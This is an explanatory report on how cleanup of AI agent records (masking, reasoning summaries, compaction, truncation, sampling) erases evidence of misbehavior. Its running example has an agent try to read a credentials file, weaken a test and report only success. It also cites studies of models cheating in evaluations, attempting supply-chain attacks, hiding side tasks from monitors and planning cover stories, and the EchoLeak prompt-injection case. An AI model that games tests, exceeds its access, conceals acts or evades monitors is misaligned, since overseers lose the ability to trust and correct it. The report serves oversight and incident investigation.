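# Output sanitization and the loss of evidence about AI agent misbehavior

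## What an AI agent's record contains and who reads it

An AI agent is an AI model, usually a large language model, that works in a loop: it picks an action such as running a command, reads the result, and picks the next action. Agents write software, search the web and operate other programs this way, and each run leaves a record of instructions, reasoning, commands and results. Software often changes that record before anyone reads it. It may hide passwords and personal data, repair broken formatting, or summarize several hundred steps in a paragraph. *Sanitization* is any step after generation that removes, masks, rewrites, repairs or condenses what the model produced. Most sanitization serves a good purpose, but it can also delete the only sign that an agent attempted something it should not have.

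Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a failing test (a short program that checks whether other code works correctly). The agent tries to open a file of credentials (passwords and access keys), and the system denies access. The agent then weakens the test so that almost any code would pass it, runs it again and reports success. The developer sees only the message "all tests pass".

That message is true, since the tests do pass, but the developer would most want to know what happened in the earlier steps, which they never saw.

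### The agent loop, line by line

The *harness* is the ordinary software around the model that passes it inputs, executes its requests and returns its output. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from the user's request and its own standing instructions, and sends it to the model. The model responds with either a final message or a *tool call*, which is a request for the harness to run something. After a tool call, the harness carries out the request, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. This cycle repeats, sometimes hundreds of times, until the model writes a final message to the user. Many models also write out their reasoning, called the *chain of thought*, before they act or answer.

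In the example, the loop produces ten lines.

| Line | Step | Content | Who or what writes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Input | The request to fix the failing test, plus standing instructions | User and harness |
| 2 | Chain of thought | The test needs a database password, and the credentials file probably holds one | Model |
| 3 | Tool call | A request to open the credentials file | Model |
| 4 | Result | An error: permission denied | Harness |
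| 5 | Chain of thought | A looser test would also pass | Model |
| 6 | Tool call (a retry by another route) | A request to edit the test so that it accepts any value | Model |
| 7 | Result | Confirmation of the edit | Harness |
| 8 | Tool call | A request to run the tests | Model |
| 9 | Result | All tests pass | Harness |
| 10 | Final output | A message reporting that all tests pass | Model |

All ten lines, before any cleanup, form the *raw trace*. Researchers also call such a record a trajectory, transcript or activity log. Some call the harness "scaffolding".

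*When to Intervene?* (2026), a study of how agents make errors and recover from them, gives the trace a compact definition. Let $g$ be the goal, $a_t$ the action at step $t$, $o_t$ the observation that comes back, and $r_t$ the agent's recorded reasoning, "if available". The trace $\tau_{\leq t}$ is the time-ordered history of these up to step $t$, and the agent draws its next action from it:

$$a_{t+1} \sim \pi(\cdot \mid g, \tau_{\leq t})$$

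Here $\pi$ is the agent's policy, the rule that assigns a probability to each possible next action. The agent turned to the test file because it had received the refusal, so the harness had to store the refusal and feed it back. The trace serves as the agent's working memory before anyone uses it as evidence, so a fairly full version of it exists while the agent runs. What happens to that version afterwards is a design choice.

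The lines also deserve different amounts of trust, because they have different authors. The harness records results as it receives them, while the model writes the chain of thought and the final message. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on agent records, stresses that the chain of thought is text the model emitted, not an observation of the computation behind it. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) accordingly recommends logging the calls and results and checking the agent's answer against them. That is sound advice, but the check has to cover the whole run. A checker that compared only the final message with the last test result would find that they agree, and would miss the edit to the test that shows the result can't be trusted.

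The agent's two questionable acts also differ in the evidence they leave behind. Bolin points out that a coding agent's main output is often the code it changes on the user's machine. The weakened test remains in its file, where a developer reviewing the changes can find it. The attempt on the credentials file changed nothing, so once lines 2 to 4 are gone, nobody can recover them by inspecting the machine's files.

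### Several versions of one run

One agent run may exist in at least five versions: what the model generated, what the harness executed, what was stored, what a monitor read and what the user saw.

*AgentAudit* (2026), a framework for evaluating agents, logs the user's original request separately from the effective prompt that the model received. The two differ greatly in Codex, where the harness inserts messages about file permissions and the working directory before the user's words, and OpenAI's server decides how to arrange the whole prompt. If the standing instructions forbade the agent to touch credentials, that rule would appear in the effective prompt but not in the user's request, so someone who had only the request could not tell whether the agent broke the rule.

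The reasoning differs more sharply between versions. Developers who build on Anthropic's Claude models never receive the raw chain of thought, whatever display setting they choose, according to *Thinking*, a page of the company's technical documentation. They can request a summary written by a different model. Otherwise they get an empty field, the default on the company's current models. In both cases they also receive an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which their software returns unread so that the model can continue its work. Codex handles reasoning similarly, with a readable summary beside an encrypted block. For customers whose contracts bar OpenAI from storing their data, OpenAI keeps the decryption key but not the data, according to Bolin. The encrypted reasoning is then held only by the customer's software, which cannot read it.

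The harness can also run a different call from the one the model requested. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lets users attach small programs called hooks to points in the loop. Anthropic's documentation describes one hook that replaces a tool call's arguments before the call runs, and another that replaces a tool's result before the model reads it. If a hook changed the request for the credentials file to a request for a harmless file, a log of only the executed calls would show an ordinary file read and omit the model's original request. A hook that blocks the call leaves better evidence, because the model receives the block as an error, like the refusal in the example.

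Codex also condenses long conversations, because a model can take in only so much text at once. When a conversation passes a set size, the harness replaces it with a shorter list of items, one of which is encrypted, and the model works from that list from then on. In a long enough run, the refused read might survive only inside the encrypted item, unless someone had saved the earlier history.

A *monitor* is a model or program that reads agent records and flags suspicious behavior. Like other readers, it sees a particular version of the record. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a monitor that read the full sequence of each model's reasoning and actions in AISI's own cybersecurity tests. AISI left GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of its analysis of reasoning because it lacked full access to theirs. Other monitors read only actions.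 When OpenAI compared the two designs in 2025, the monitor that also read the chain of thought was far more effective. In the running example, an actions-only monitor would still catch the attempt on the credentials file and the edit to the test, but it would miss whatever the model wrote about why it did them.

### Who reads the record, and for what

Users read the record to check whether the work is right. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) argues that as agents do more work faster, the bottleneck moves from producing results to checking whether they are correct and trustworthy. It adds that giving the user every event does not solve this, because someone must still work out which events matter for a given conclusion. This is a strong reason to condense the record, since a user can easily read ten lines but not several hundred.

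The operator, the company that deploys the agent, reviews records from many runs. According to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), monitoring after deployment serves to confirm that a system works reliably and as expected, track unforeseen outputs and drift, and spot unexpected consequences in new settings. An operator might not care much about one weakened test but would care a good deal if its agents weakened tests every week.

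The developer's safety staff want to know what the model tends to do and why, so that they can fix any misbehavior. In 2025, OpenAI staff noticed agents exploiting flaws in their training tasks and patched the bugs that made each exploit possible. The rate of exploitation then fell. These questions are hardest to answer about *scheming*, which means pursuing an unintended goal while deliberately hiding this from overseers. An *overseer* is any person or system, inside or outside the developer, responsible for noticing and judging an agent's misbehavior.

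The example does not show whether the agent schemed. It fits AISI's definition of cheating, which is taking any out-of-scope or forbidden action to reach a goal by a shortcut, but that label does not imply an intent to deceive. The agent may have believed the fault was in the test and loosened it in good faith. Or it may have written, just before the edit, that the developer was unlikely to look. Only the chain of thought would distinguish the two cases, because the actions and the final message would be the same. Asking the agent afterwards is a poor substitute for reading the chain of thought. Every model in AISI's analysis attempted to cheat some of the time, and when asked about it, models described their actions as wrong in fewer than half of cases. The chain of thought is also incomplete, since models often cheated without reasoning about it in writing.

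Incident investigators read an agent's record to find out what caused a failure. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) examines EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that allowed an email with hidden instructions to extract a user's confidential data. The public advisories describe the attack but don't show why the assistant complied. It may have mistaken the hidden commands for the user's own, or recognized them as malicious and obeyed anyway. To tell which, investigators would need the email as the model received it, the intermediate prompts, the outputs and the reasoning. Ezell and colleagues want logs from every component, including the filters and parsers in the harness, and they ask developers to retain the actions an agent attempted as well as those it completed. Investigators sometimes get this much. *Brief independent investigation of agents'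 behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) draws on more than a thousand unredacted transcripts that OpenAI shared.

Regulators usually read an account of an incident written by the developer. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a developer that has signed the code must report a serious incident within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) lists the contents of such a report, including a timeline, the chain of events, the model's involvement and a root cause analysis. California, New York and Illinois also require developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents". The legal institute LawAI argues that such duties are justified because companies know far more about the technology than governments do and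 might otherwise be reluctant to disclose serious events. The chain of events in a report can be no more complete than the records the developer kept.

These readers mostly depend on records that someone else produced. Wang and colleagues observe that in audits, the party that reads a trace is often not the party that produced it.

### Showing and keeping

Sanitization would do little damage to evidence if it only changed copies. One Claude Code hook works this way, replacing the text on the user's screen but leaving the original in the stored transcript and the model's input. Ezell and colleagues propose the same separation for incident reports, in which the report includes a redacted log and the developer keeps the complete one in case investigators need it. In the example, the developer could see a single tidy line while all ten stayed in restricted storage.

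A system can clean its displayed output without destroying its stored record, but many do both in one step, often because the displayed version is the only one. Apache's *Agent Runtime Trace* describes one such tool, a sandbox where developers build and test agents. The software collects a timeline of each run in memory and sends it to the developer's screen without storing it on the server. Agents sometimes print access keys or personal data as they work, so the documentation advises operators to change a setting before running agents where the wrong people might see the trace. That setting hides printed output by never capturing it. Basic events such as model calls and errors still appear, and the printed text still reaches the server's ordinary logs if anyone saves those, but no fuller trace exists for an investigator to request. The timeline also stops at 2,000 events by default. The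 software marks the cutoff and drops everything after it.

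## How cleanup steps alter or remove parts of the record

Truncation with a marker does limited damage because a reader can see where the recorded events stop. Many other kinds of cleanup leave no marker, or leave one that a later program discards. For each kind, an overseer needs to know what disappears, whether anyone can recover it, whether a mark remains, and who or what made the change. The table gives these details for the ten-line run in which the agent tried to open a credentials file and then weakened a test. It describes the usual arrangement, and an operator who keeps a copy of the original can do better on most of these points.

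| Kind of cleanup | What disappears | Can anyone recover it? | Does a mark remain? | Who or what makes the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking an output | The request in line 3, if a filter stops it | Only if the filter stores what it stops | Usually an error or refusal notice | A filter run by the developer or operator |
| Masking values | The path of the credentials file in line 3 | Only from an unmasked copy | Usually a placeholder | Logging software |
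| Repair or silent retry | Any failed first version of a tool call | Only if the harness stores every attempt | Usually none | The harness |
| Summary of reasoning | The wording of lines 2 and 5, and perhaps their meaning | By the vendor, if someone kept the encrypted copy | An empty field or a summary, plus a count of the hidden text's length | A second model run by the vendor |
| Structure-only logging | The text of all ten lines, though names, order and times remain | Only if another log captured it | Sometimes | The framework's default or the operator's setting |
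| Truncation | Everything past a size limit | Only from a longer copy | Often | The harness or logging software |
| Sampling | Whole runs | Only if another log captured them | None in the runs that remain | The operator |
| Compaction | Old steps and instructions | Only from a copy saved beforehand | The summary, which does not list its omissions | Usually the agent's own model, at the harness's request |
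| Cleanup after an incident | Files, programs and logs on a machine | Only from a backup or disk copy | Sometimes a maintenance record | Staff or an automatic reset |

### Blocking and masking

*Blocking* stops an output before it reaches its recipient, which may be a person or another program. It has the strongest justification of any cleanup step because unsafe output can do harm as soon as it arrives. A program may immediately run a destructive command it receives, and nobody can take back a password posted on a public page. But blocking an output doesn't require destroying it. A filter can keep a destructive command from the system that would execute it and still save the command in a restricted log.

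Filters differ in how they mark what they block or remove. When someone tries to make one of Anthropic's newer models repeat its hidden reasoning in an answer, the company's API (the interface through which other software uses the model) may refuse and return the label "reasoning_extraction", so the operator knows that a block occurred and roughly why. Anthropic also removes some passages of reasoning for safety and sends an encrypted block labelled "redacted_thinking" in their place. However, Anthropic warns in its documentation that customer software that keeps only blocks labelled "thinking" silently drops the redacted ones, which leaves no sign of the redaction in the customer's log.

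*Masking* replaces chosen values, such as passwords, names or card numbers, and leaves the text around them. This is easy to get wrong. Instructor PHP's *Eval Traces and Artifacts*, the documentation for a programming library for building and testing agents, describes an early version that stored a short excerpt of each value. A card number fitted inside the excerpt, so the software recorded it in full. The current version replaces the arguments of a tool call with their size, an outline of their structure, and a hash, which is a fixed-length fingerprint computed from the content. It treats results and error messages the same way, because an error message often repeats the input that caused it.

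When a cleanup step replaces text with a hash, nobody can turn the hash back into the original text. But an investigator who suspects that the agent requested a particular file can reconstruct the request, hash it and check whether the two hashes match. They will match only if the reconstruction is exact.

The damage from masking depends on which value the software hides. An overseer loses almost nothing when the software hides the database password, but when it hides the path of the credentials file, the overseer sees only that the agent failed to open some file, which happens constantly in ordinary programming.

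Operators also have a practical reason to mask a copy of the conversation instead of the live one. On Anthropic's newest models, each encrypted reasoning block is valid only after the exact messages that preceded it, so if an operator edits an earlier message, the API may reject the next request.

### Repairs and silent retries

*Repair* turns a malformed output into one that software can use. Agents need it because a tool call must follow an exact format, and models sometimes get the format wrong. According to Anthropic, for example, Claude Opus 5 occasionally writes a tool call as ordinary text when its reasoning is switched off. A harness can correct such a call itself, or discard it and query the model again. A *silent retry* is a second attempt that the harness makes without recording the first.

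Most discarded attempts are unimportant mistakes, and a user would not want a long run to stop over a missing bracket. But suppose the bracket was missing from the agent's request for the credentials file. The harness can't parse the request, so it discards it and asks again, and this time the model edits the test file instead. A log of valid tool calls would then begin with that edit and omit the request for the credentials file, even though no one had chosen to hide it.

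Vendors' servers also alter requests to prevent errors. If a developer's software switches reasoning on or off partway through a turn, Anthropic's API silently disables reasoning for that request and may strip earlier reasoning blocks that would make the conversation invalid. Anthropic advises developers to check for reasoning blocks to confirm that the model was reasoning. When a suspicious action has no written reasoning before it, the cause may therefore be a settings conflict.

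### Logs that keep the structure and drop the content

*Structure-only logging* records details of an event, such as its name, time and outcome, but leaves out the text. Software often does this by default, without anyone deciding that it should.

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for the records that software emits about its own operation. Its *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* lists the fields a program can record when it calls a model. The server's address is "Recommended", but the model's input and output messages are "Opt-In". In the standard's example, the input messages include a tool call, its argument and its result. If an agent requested a credentials file and was refused, the request and the refusal would both be in the input messages, so this record would lack them unless the developer had opted in.

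An older version of OpenTelemetry's conventions stated more bluntly that user input and model output "SHOULD NOT be captured by default". OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations* cites privacy, since people may type personal information into an application, and the strain of sending large amounts of text to a logging system. These are good reasons, and privacy law often favors limiting what is captured too. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* still lists the conventions' status as "Development", so the defaults may change.

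Instructor PHP is stricter about reasoning, which it never writes to its stored traces. It keeps tool names, their order, timings and a flag for each error, because its automatic tests rely on them. By default, the running example is recorded as a failed call to open a file, a successful edit and a successful test run. An overseer could ask a useful question about that sequence but could not answer it from the log. Developers can explicitly turn on full traces, but even these omit the messages that the model received at each step. Each step's input contains the whole conversation so far, so storing these messages for a run of $n$ steps would record the conversation about $n$ times.

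Apache's Gofannon, the sandbox with the 2,000-event limit, separates structure from content differently. It treats error messages as structure and keeps them in full even when an operator turns off the capture of printed output. However, it records such an error only when the agent's whole run fails. The agent in the example carried on after the refusal, so line 4 would not produce an error event. Lists of "structural" events reflect what engineers need for debugging, and engineers don't consider a denied request a bug if the agent works around it.

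### Summaries in place of reasoning

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic withhold their models' raw reasoning from outside developers and offer summaries instead. OpenAI began doing this in September 2024 with o1, its first series of reasoning models, and gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons. In *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Willison, who builds software with language models, took this to mean preventing other companies from training on the reasoning. He called the policy "a big step backwards" for developers who need to know how a model processed their prompt.

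Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave developers its full reasoning, whereas the Claude 4 models return a summary, according to *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026), from Amazon Web Services. Anthropic says the purpose of the summaries is "preventing misuse". On a support page, Anthropic explains that it encrypts reasoning to prevent distillation, which means training one model on another's output to copy its abilities. It argues that a model trained this way can gain dangerous abilities without the safeguards that Anthropic built to prevent uses such as cyberattacks.

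Google replaced raw reasoning with summaries in AI Studio, its tool for developers. According to VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind*, product manager Logan Kilpatrick called the change "purely cosmetic" and said that very few users of the Gemini app read the reasoning. In *Massive Regression*, a complaint thread on Google's developer forum, a Google product lead acknowledged that raw reasoning might become "a critical requirement of all AI systems" as models do more of their work inside it.

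A vendor can limit who reads the reasoning for all of these reasons and still show it to its own safety staff and to investigators under a confidentiality agreement.

The summaries are also off by default. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* states that the API omits them unless a developer opts in, and Google requires a similar setting. Anthropic's current models return an empty field by default, so a developer who changes no settings will log no readable reasoning from any of the three companies.

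Requesting a reasoning summary does not always produce one. A reply in the OpenAI forum thread *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary* gave the company's internal view that missing summaries were "known and expected" for the o3 model under some conditions, particularly when the request included tools. Agents nearly always use tools, so the problem affected the requests for which an overseer would most want a summary. In 2026, a respondent in another thread, *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*, confirmed that one summary setting was returning nothing on GPT-5.4 and two related models. According to Google's *Gemini thinking*, the company's newer interface can also return an empty summary for several reasons, including that the model did little reasoning.

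An empty field is therefore ambiguous, but OpenAI's API also reports how many tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) the model used for reasoning. In the documentation's sample response, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens were reasoning that the developer never received. A large count beside an empty summary shows roughly how much reasoning the model wrote at that point, but not its content.

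Some Anthropic models write short progress updates between tool calls for the person watching the agent. A developer who requests summaries of the model's reasoning receives these updates in the same form and cannot tell the two apart. An overseer could therefore mistake an update for the reasoning behind the model's next action.

### How well summaries preserve signs of misbehavior

Anthropic says its summaries preserve the key ideas of the reasoning. The closest available test of whether they preserve warning signs is *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR gave each agent a main task, such as a programming exercise, and a side task to complete without alerting a monitor. The monitor received the transcript and the main task but not the instructions for the side task, and scored how likely the agent was to be doing something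 else. METR set the alarm threshold so that each monitor wrongly flagged 5% of innocent runs.

The researchers then counted how often monitors caught the agents that had completed the side task. For GPT-5, whose raw reasoning OpenAI supplied, the average catch rate was 52% when the monitors read only the actions and outputs, and 80% when they also read the reasoning. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, METR had only summaries of the reasoning, and the rate rose from 72% to 78% when the monitors read those too.

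Raw reasoning added 28 percentage points and summarized reasoning added 6. Summarization may explain the difference, as METR suggests, but the experiment can't establish this. Monitors already caught Claude often without seeing its reasoning, which left less room for improvement, and the two models' results came from different sets of runs. The study also used only six main tasks and nine side tasks. A decisive test would give monitors the same runs twice, once with the raw reasoning and once with the vendor's summary.

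*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) found that the hidden reasoning they recovered was more detailed than the vendors' summaries of it.

Summarization can also help an overseer if the summary is designed to expose misbehavior. *Hodoscope* (2026) describes a tool that condenses each agent action into two lines, one for what the agent did and one for its probable motive. The summarizing model's instructions require it to report failures as failures, with wording such as "Attempted to".

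Line 3 of the running example would still be described as an attempt after this treatment. However, the instructions also call for generic descriptions, so that the same action in two projects produces nearly the same text. "Attempted to read a credentials file" could become "attempted to read a file", and the reviewer would not learn that the file held credentials, which is why the attempt mattered.

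*Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (2025) found that monitors detected more harmful tasks when a model summarized each step and then combined the summaries into a report. The gain was larger with the newer of the two monitor models. The summarizing model used the agent's recorded actions, which the overseer it served could still check, whereas a developer who receives a vendor's summary has no readable original to compare it with.

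People may also trust a summary more than they should. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) studied how people check the work of agents that operate a computer. Participants who read existing traces missed small errors with large effects. Condensing a trace into steps made it less tiresome to read, but the researchers concluded that it also encouraged overreliance. They recommended an overview that lets readers easily open the details.

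### Truncation, sampling and compaction

*Truncation* cuts off whatever exceeds a size limit. Gofannon shortens any message longer than 4 kilobytes and adds a note of how many bytes it removed, which is about as good a mark as truncation can leave. *Sampling* keeps some runs and discards the rest. If an operator keeps each run with probability $p$, and a certain kind of misbehavior occurs in $k$ runs, the chance that at least one of them survives is

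$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If a system keeps a random 1% of runs, misbehavior that occurs in ten runs has about a 10% chance of appearing in the record at all, and misbehavior that occurs in a hundred has about a 63% chance. Sampling therefore works reasonably well for estimating how often agents weaken tests, but an investigator who needs one particular run has only a 1% chance of finding it.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) defines *compaction* as replacing an agent's working history with a shorter version. Usually the harness prompts the agent's own model to write a summary, removes the history from the working context and continues from the summary. Codex applies compaction to long conversations.

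Several studies have measured what compaction summaries leave out. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) asked agents to rebuild existing programs from scratch under three rules against cheating: no copying the original, no internet access and no deriving the new version from the old one. A separate model checked each summary for the rules. On average, about one of the three was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth, though this varied widely between models. In real sessions between users and coding agents, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone about six times more often than descriptions of what to build.

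Salle and colleagues explain this by noting that the agent can reread its code on disk, but a rule that a user typed once exists only in the conversation. The loss is hard to detect from performance scores, which barely changed when the researchers compacted conversations more often for the two models with the largest context windows.

Other tests found heavier losses. In *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (2026), 53% of safety rules remained after one round of compaction and 10% after five, although the prompt instructed the model to keep them. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a review, cites a test in which an average of only 17% of users' constraints remained after compaction. Salle and colleagues note that this test mostly used open-weight models and simulated the compaction, so it may overstate the problem for the strongest agents.

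The losses seem to come from rewriting more than from shortening. The review notes that most of the rules survived when a separate step extracted them and pinned them in place. It also cites an experiment in which replacing old tool results with a placeholder worked as well as summarizing them, at lower cost. In the version Salle and colleagues tested, the placeholder leaves the tool's name and arguments in place, so the record in the running example would keep the request for the credentials file and lose only the text of the refusal.

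These experiments measured whether instructions survived compaction, not whether a summary would mention the agent's own forbidden attempts. But investigators need the instructions as evidence too. Suppose the user banned access to a credentials file, compaction dropped the ban, and the agent then tried to open the file. The agent broke a rule that was no longer in its context, which is a fault in the harness and not a sign of scheming. To distinguish this from a knowing violation, an investigator needs the context from just before the attempt. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends that a record of a compaction failure identify the version of the compaction policy and point to the original events that should have survived.

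Saving the full history before each compaction would also work, and it need not harm the agent's performance. Salle and colleagues saved the history to a file that the agent could consult. On a test of reproducing research papers, two models scored about as well as before, but an older model's score fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. An operator who wants the copy only as evidence can store it where the agent never sees it.

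### Cleanup after an incident

After an incident, staff may shut down programs that an agent started, delete files it left behind, replace exposed passwords and rebuild the affected machines. They need to act quickly because a leftover program may still be running and an exposed password works until someone changes it. But these steps can destroy evidence that no log contains, such as the programs in a machine's memory or the exact state of its files.

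Even a small repair can erase evidence. A developer who discovers the weakened test in the running example will probably restore the original from version control, the system that stores successive versions of code. Unless the agent had committed its edit (saved it there as a new version), restoring the file erases the only copy of the edit outside the agent's trace. Many agents also work in containers, which are isolated environments that software creates for a task and deletes afterwards, along with any logs stored only inside them. Staff can usually avoid these losses by copying the disk and the logs before they start the cleanup, although they may reasonably decide to stop an attack in progress first.

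### Cleanup by the operator and concealment by the agent

The agent itself can also cause evidence to be lost by leaving things out of its report, presenting an act as something else or, if it has permission to change the log, deleting entries. *Concealment* means doing any of these to keep an overseer from finding out. It can leave the same gap in the record as a logging default, but the operator should respond to a default by changing the setting and to concealment by no longer trusting the agent.

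A model's raw reasoning sometimes reveals an intent to deceive. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) presents two cases in which a model withheld information from a user. In one, the model acknowledged the omission in its reasoning and planned a cover story. In the other, it described the omission as offering "a different perspective" and did not admit any deceit. Structure-only logging would remove the evidence in both cases. A monitor with access to the full reasoning would have a good chance of recognizing the first but might well miss the second.

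When the agent's reasoning is missing from the record, an investigator has to look at how the gap arose. An agent that had no permission to change a log did not delete lines from it. A default setting tends to remove the same field from every run, so a gap that appears only around forbidden acts is more suspicious. Even that pattern can have an innocent explanation, because a filter that hides credentials will remove text wherever an agent has handled them. A placeholder marking removed text helps only if the harness wrote it and the agent could not have.

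Compaction is the hardest case because the harness triggers the cleanup but the agent's own model performs it. If the summary in the running example omitted the refused request, the model might have judged the request unimportant or might have meant to hide it, and the summary alone would not show which. Comparing the summary with the saved history would show what the model omitted, and the model's reasoning while it wrote the summary, if saved, might show why.

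## What a raw record can show that a cleaned output cannot

Losing part of a record matters only if an overseer would have learned something from the missing part. The usual argument that they would has two premises and a conclusion:

1. An agent's misbehavior often shows in what it attempted and why, and not in the outcome.
2. Cleanup can make a blocked attempt look like no attempt.
3. An overseer who sees only the cleaned result therefore cannot tell a run with a blocked attempt from a run without one.

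All three statements are true of many runs, but they need some qualification.

### Attempts and outcomes

In July 2026, AISI discovered that AI models had acted against real people during its cybersecurity tests. In the most severe case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which means slipping malicious code into software that other people depend on. It submitted the code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. According to AISI (2026), this caused no real-world harm, so a review that looked only for damage would have missed it. AISI still called it a serious incident and spent months investigating it.

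An attempt is often better evidence about an agent than the outcome, because the outcome also depends on the agent's surroundings. In the running example, file permissions stopped the agent from reading the credentials, but the same request would have succeeded on a machine with looser permissions. To predict what the agent will do on the next machine, an operator should give more weight to the request than to the refusal.

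Some misbehavior, such as the weakened test, is visible in the outcome. An attempt is not always misbehavior. To judge a denied request, an overseer needs to know which file the agent requested, what rules it had received and, if possible, why it requested the file.

### How blocking can hide an attempt

If a system logs only the structure of requests, or silently retries after a refusal, the stored trace can lose some or all of a refused request. Another record may survive, because many operating systems can keep their own log of denied file requests, and cleaning up the agent's trace does not change that log. A blocked attempt is therefore most likely to disappear when a system keeps a single log and does not mark where it removed something.

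Blocking can also hide how far an agent would have gone. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes a test in which another model simulated the whole environment, so no action had real effects. AISI turned off the classifiers that normally block such activity to measure "what the model attempts with no interventions". It found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models. With the classifiers on, a log might have contained the first blocked request of an attack but none of the steps that would have followed.

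Operators of live systems can't safely turn off their filters to see what happens. If a filter stops an attack early, the blocked requests may be the only evidence of it the operators get, which is a good reason to store those requests.

An agent that met a refusal may mention it in its report, so the argument's conclusion is too strong if it means that a final output never contains a clue. It is more useful to ask how much the output should change an overseer's estimate of how likely it is that something went wrong.

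### An invented example

Suppose an operator runs an agent 1,000 times (the numbers here are invented). The agent attempts something forbidden in 20 runs and is honest in the other 980. A final output counts as clean if it reports success and mentions no problem. The output is clean in 18 of the 20 runs with an attempt and in 950 of the 980 honest runs. An automatic check of the raw traces flags 17 of the 20 runs with an attempt and wrongly flags 10 of the 980 honest ones.

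| What the operator knows about a run | Runs with an attempt | Honest runs | Chance of an attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 980 | 2% |
| The final output is clean | 18 | 950 | 1.9% |
| The final output is not clean | 2 | 30 | 6.3% |
| The check flagged the raw trace | 17 | 10 | 63% |
| The check did not flag the raw trace | 3 | 970 | 0.3% |

The last column divides the runs with an attempt by all the runs in that row:

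$$P(\text{attempt}\mid\text{clean output})=\frac{18}{18+950}\approx 1.9\%$$

$$P(\text{attempt}\mid\text{flagged trace})=\frac{17}{17+10}\approx 63\%$$

A clean output provides almost no reassurance because both kinds of run produce one at nearly the same rate, 90% and 97%. The check flags 85% of the runs with an attempt but only about 1% of the honest ones, so a flag is about 83 times as likely when there was an attempt. By Bayes' rule, a flag raises the odds of an attempt from 1 to 49 to about 1.7 to 1, a probability of 63%.

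An operator who instead reviewed the 32 runs whose outputs were not clean would find only 2 of the 20 attempts, compared with 17 if they reviewed the 27 flagged runs.

These results depend on the assumed rates. If agents reliably reported their refused requests in their final messages, the outputs would be nearly as useful as the traces. If attempts were ten times rarer and the check's error rates stayed the same, only about 14% of flags would point to real attempts, and the rest would be false alarms. A flag is a reason to read the trace, which is possible only if the operator has kept it.

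### Cleanup cannot add information

A standard theorem in information theory, the *data-processing inequality*, puts a general limit on what cleanup can do. Let $A$ be what happened in a run (for example, whether it contained a forbidden attempt), $R$ the raw record and $C$ a cleaned version made from $R$ alone. The mutual information $I(A;R)$ is the average amount by which reading $R$ reduces uncertainty about $A$, measured in bits. The theorem states that

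$$I(A;C)\le I(A;R)$$

In words, cleaning a record cannot add information about what happened. It can only preserve that information or lose some of it.

The proof is short. The information in both versions together can be written in two ways:

$$I(A;R)+I(A;C\mid R)=I(A;C)+I(A;R\mid C)$$

Here $I(A;C\mid R)$ is what the cleaned version would add for someone who had already read the raw record. It is zero, since everything in $C$ came from $R$. That leaves

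$$I(A;R)-I(A;C)=I(A;R\mid C)$$

and the right-hand side cannot be negative. It is also an exact measure of the damage: what an overseer who has read the cleaned version could still learn from the raw one.

In the invented example, an operator who knows only that 2% of runs contain an attempt has about 0.14 bits of uncertainty about whether a given run contains one. Learning whether the final output is clean removes about 1% of that uncertainty, while learning whether the check flagged the trace removes about 61%. Since the check computes its verdict from the raw trace, the trace must contain at least that much information.

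Cleanup sometimes removes nothing that matters. When the harness masks a database password, it loses practically no information about $A$. The theorem also assumes that the cleanup uses only the raw trace. A report that also uses the operating system's log of denied requests may be more informative than the trace alone, but the extra information comes from that log.

### Telling an accident from scheming

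An overseer who knows that an agent attempted something forbidden also needs to know why, because the right response depends on the cause. Possible explanations include an accident, reward hacking, deception of an automated grader, and scheming.

An *accident* is a forbidden act that results from a mistake or misunderstanding. *Reward hacking* means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, without doing what the task was meant to require. A *grader* is a program or model that scores an agent's work. An agent deceives a grader by producing something meant to make the grader accept a falsehood.

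| Explanation | What it would mean in the running example | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Accident | The agent took the credentials file for ordinary settings and believed that the test was wrong | Reasoning that contains the mistaken belief, and a change of behavior once someone corrects it |
| Reward hacking | The agent weakened the test because passing tests earned it a high score | The same shortcut wherever the same flaw exists, with little effort to hide it |
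| Deception of an automated grader | The agent also added a false comment so that a grader would accept the weaker test | Output that contradicts what the agent had just seen or written, and that would help only if the grader believed it |
| Scheming | The agent wanted the password for a purpose of its own and kept the attempt out of its report | Pursuit of the same goal in different tasks, with concealment from people or better conduct when the agent believes someone is watching |

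The message "all tests pass" is compatible with all four explanations. They can also overlap, since deceiving a grader is often a means of reward hacking. Scheming is the hardest to establish because it requires evidence of both a hidden goal and an intent to hide it, and a single trace seldom contains both.

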